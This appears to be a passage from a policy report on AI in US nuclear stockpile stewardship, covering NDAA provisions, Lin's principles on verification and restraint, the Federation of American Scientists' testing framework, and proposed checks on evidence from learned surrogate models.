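The US Congress addressed stockpile stewardship directly in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of that year's defence authorisation act. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force, in which Congress welcomed AI as a way to "enhance U.S. capabilities for modeling weapons functionality in support of stockpile stewardship", make communications and early-warning networks more secure, and plan more efficiently. Congress also urged care that AI not make the country's most critical weapons easier to compromise.

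The second part is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways that could happen: through the functioning of weapons systems, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, or the loss of the principle that people must act to carry out the President's decision. Encode, which helped develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorisation remains under human control. The wording is weaker than that description, because Congress wrote "should not" and attached no test, penalty or duty to report.

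The reference to the functioning of weapons systems could cover stockpile tools. For example, if a machine-learning model wrongly predicted that a substitute material would last 30 years, and warheads containing it failed after 15, AI would have compromised how the weapons function. But the section does not require a laboratory to validate such a model before relying on it.

Congress does not appear to have amended Section 1638 since. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117* restricts NNSA's AI money to the agency's nuclear security missions. The laboratories may still help other agencies if the work does not interfere with those missions, and agencies outside the Department of Energy must pay the full cost. The section does not set how accurate NNSA's models must be. The same act wrote NNSA's five-year schedule for new or modified weapons into law, according to the Federation of American Scientists'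 *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. That schedule leaves less time for validation.

Congress has written more detailed AI rules for the Defense Department. The 2026 act includes a framework for assessing the department's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Its draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and the committee's summary lists security standards for AI agents. These rules would apply to the military, but the weapons laboratories' surrogates and agents belong to the Department of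 Energy. Congress was still considering the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December.

A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), might cover some stockpile simulation tools. It would forbid using AI to remove a person from actions critical to informing presidential decisions, "including" those on nuclear use. The word "including" means the ban could extend to other decisions, such as ordering a nuclear test, which depends on warhead assessments. The bill would apply to any AI used by or shared with the Defense Department, so a laboratory's model might qualify. But a laboratory could comply by keeping a person in the process, even if that person relied on a faulty model.

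| Rule or promise | Order to use weapons | Warning | Planning | Warhead assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy and joint US–British–French paper, 2022 | Covered | Probably covered | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 (not binding) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
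| Section 1638 (US law) | Covered | AI welcomed | AI welcomed | AI welcomed, if it does not compromise how weapons function |
| Senate committee's draft, 2026 (not law) | AI banned | General rules on military AI only | General rules on military AI only | Not covered |

### Lin's principles and the problem of verification

Lin proposes five principles for governments that are deciding where to use AI in their nuclear forces:

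1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command and control.
2. A state should judge the risks of AI together with its forces and strategy.
3. States are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI, because they could not verify them.
4. Each state can reduce the risks from its own AI through restraint.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to check who has access to weapons.

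The third principle is the most contentious. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI work takes place indoors, and civilian companies do most of it. Even inspectors inside the building could not tell what a computer is doing unless they saw the code that is actually running, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable". A state that signed one would also give up useful military and civilian technology without knowing whether its rivals had done the same.

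Stockpile simulation would be even harder to inspect, because an inspector would have to see some of a state's most secret data to tell whether the work was on old warheads or new ones.

How much this matters depends on what a state could gain by cheating. If it secretly used AI to find a rival's submarines, it might gain a decisive military advantage, so the rival would be foolish to rely on a promise. A state that secretly let a computer launch its missiles would mainly endanger itself, which may be why Biden and Xi could agree on human control without inspections. Secretly improving its assessments of old warheads would do a rival little harm, but the same tools could help the state design new ones. Rivals worried about new warheads would do better to limit things they can observe, such as nuclear explosions and deployed missiles.

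### What states can do without inspections

The simplest response is unilateral restraint. If a state keeps unreliable AI out of its own warning system, it is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rivals do. But this does not help against a rival's AI, and a government can quietly abandon its own restraint.

States could also agree on what their promises mean. RSIS lists questions that the UN resolution leaves open, including how to define human control and what counts as oversight. According to Lin, the Political Declaration on military AI that the Biden administration promoted similarly let each state decide what words such as "responsible" and "appropriate" meant. A more useful definition might require that an officer who receives a warning have at least one source of information that did not pass through the AI. Rivals could not check compliance, but each state would know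 what it had promised.

Experts can discuss such details in unofficial meetings (Track II talks). The European Leadership Network suggested that governments focus on keeping human control while experts work on practical ways to assure oversight. It also recommended a halt on the riskiest AI models until states agreed on how to assess the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) proposed confidence-building measures, steps that make rivals' intentions easier to read. The US State Department sponsored both studies.

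Weapons scientists could hold similar exchanges without revealing secrets. They might compare how well their methods predict a published fusion experiment and share what they learned about false confidence. This could help each side avoid alarming errors about its own stockpile, though it would not show either side what the other's simulations were for.

### Should stockpile tools have rules of their own?

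To help governments apply restraint, Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. Mistakes should do little harm, and companies should already be pursuing something similar. People should have time to review the output and a known correct answer to check it against. The rest of the system should work without the AI, and separate safeguards should limit the worst failures. The case for using a tool is better the more of these conditions it meets, though they do not add up to a score.

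Sandia's tool for inspecting ceramic parts meets most or all of them. A surrogate that estimates the margin in an old warhead's nuclear explosion meets fewer. Scientists have months to review its results and can still run the slow simulation code without it. But no company has a close equivalent, a mistake could affect every warhead of one type, and scientists have no new nuclear test to compare it with.

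The promises on human control leave out these tools, but this does little harm because people already sign the assessments. The greater danger is that a laboratory director signs an assessment that rests on a faulty model, so a useful rule for stockpile tools would cover the evidence behind the assessment. The closest existing rule is a principle in NNSA's 2023 AI strategy that high-consequence decisions should rely only on AI that has been validated or that a person has reviewed. That principle is not law, and a laboratory could satisfy it with a review that never compared the model's results with measurements.

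### The Federation of American Scientists' framework

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard set of tests for AI in stockpile stewardship and nuclear command. Testers would measure how often a model produces false statements when given data like that in its real task. They would watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether the operators trust it too much. They would also attack the model, for instance by corrupting its training data.

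NNSA, Strategic Command and three Pentagon bodies would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would carry it out. That office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would join the Nuclear Weapons Council. The work would mainly require skilled staff and test data that may be highly secret. Enforcement would be weakest at the weapons laboratories, because they work for NNSA and not the Pentagon. NNSA would probably have to run the tests there itself, with the council checking that it did.

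The Federation rates models of warhead ageing as less risky than AI in warning systems, but warns that a poorly secured model could leak weapons data. The rating is reasonable, but the three tests are not enough for a surrogate. The invented surrogate described earlier inherited an 8 per cent error in pressure from its simulation code. Even if it resisted every attack and attentive operators used it correctly, its answers would still be wrong. The framework would also need a test that compares each model with measurements not used to build it.

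### Three checks on the evidence

One such check is to have a second laboratory independently reproduce any important result. In the earlier invented example, a surrogate cut the computing from 1,000,000 hours to 51,000. If a second laboratory repeated the work with its own code, the total would be 102,000 hours, about a tenth of what the slow code alone would need. Finding enough qualified people would be harder than finding the computing time. NNSA could order this work under the existing law on dual validation teams, and Congress could make it compulsory.

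Laboratories could also record what went into each model. For a surrogate, the record would include the code version, material data and range of inputs. For an inspection tool, it would include which parts and instruments the images came from and who decided which parts were faulty. If someone found an error in a code, laboratories could use these records to identify the surrogates that had inherited it. The 2026 defence act provides a precedent by having intelligence agencies document where an AI system's data came from, how the system was tested and what its limitations are, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

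Record-keeping would take little computing but a lot of staff time, especially for old inspection data, and spies would value the finished records. A laboratory could not list the training data of a commercial language model unless the company disclosed it. NNSA could require records and disclosure in its contracts, and GAO could audit them.

The strictest proposal is a rule that no assessment may rest on a learned model alone. If a surrogate gave 100,000 answers, analysts could run the slow code again for the 100 closest to failure. At 10 hours a run, this would take 1,000 hours, adding about 2 per cent to the original 51,000. These runs would reveal the surrogate's own errors near a cliff, but finding errors it shared with the code would take experiments. Experiments cost much more, and for some questions about the nuclear explosion no adequate experiment exists. In those cases the rule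 would force a laboratory to report that it did not know the answer.

Such a rule could suppress useful warnings if it applied to every result. A better version would let a model's output start an investigation but not end one, because false reassurance is harder to correct than a false alarm. Congress could enforce it by requiring the laboratory directors to list in their yearly reports every conclusion that depends on a learned model, along with the independent evidence for it. Reviewers with security clearances would have to check that evidence on the public's behalf.
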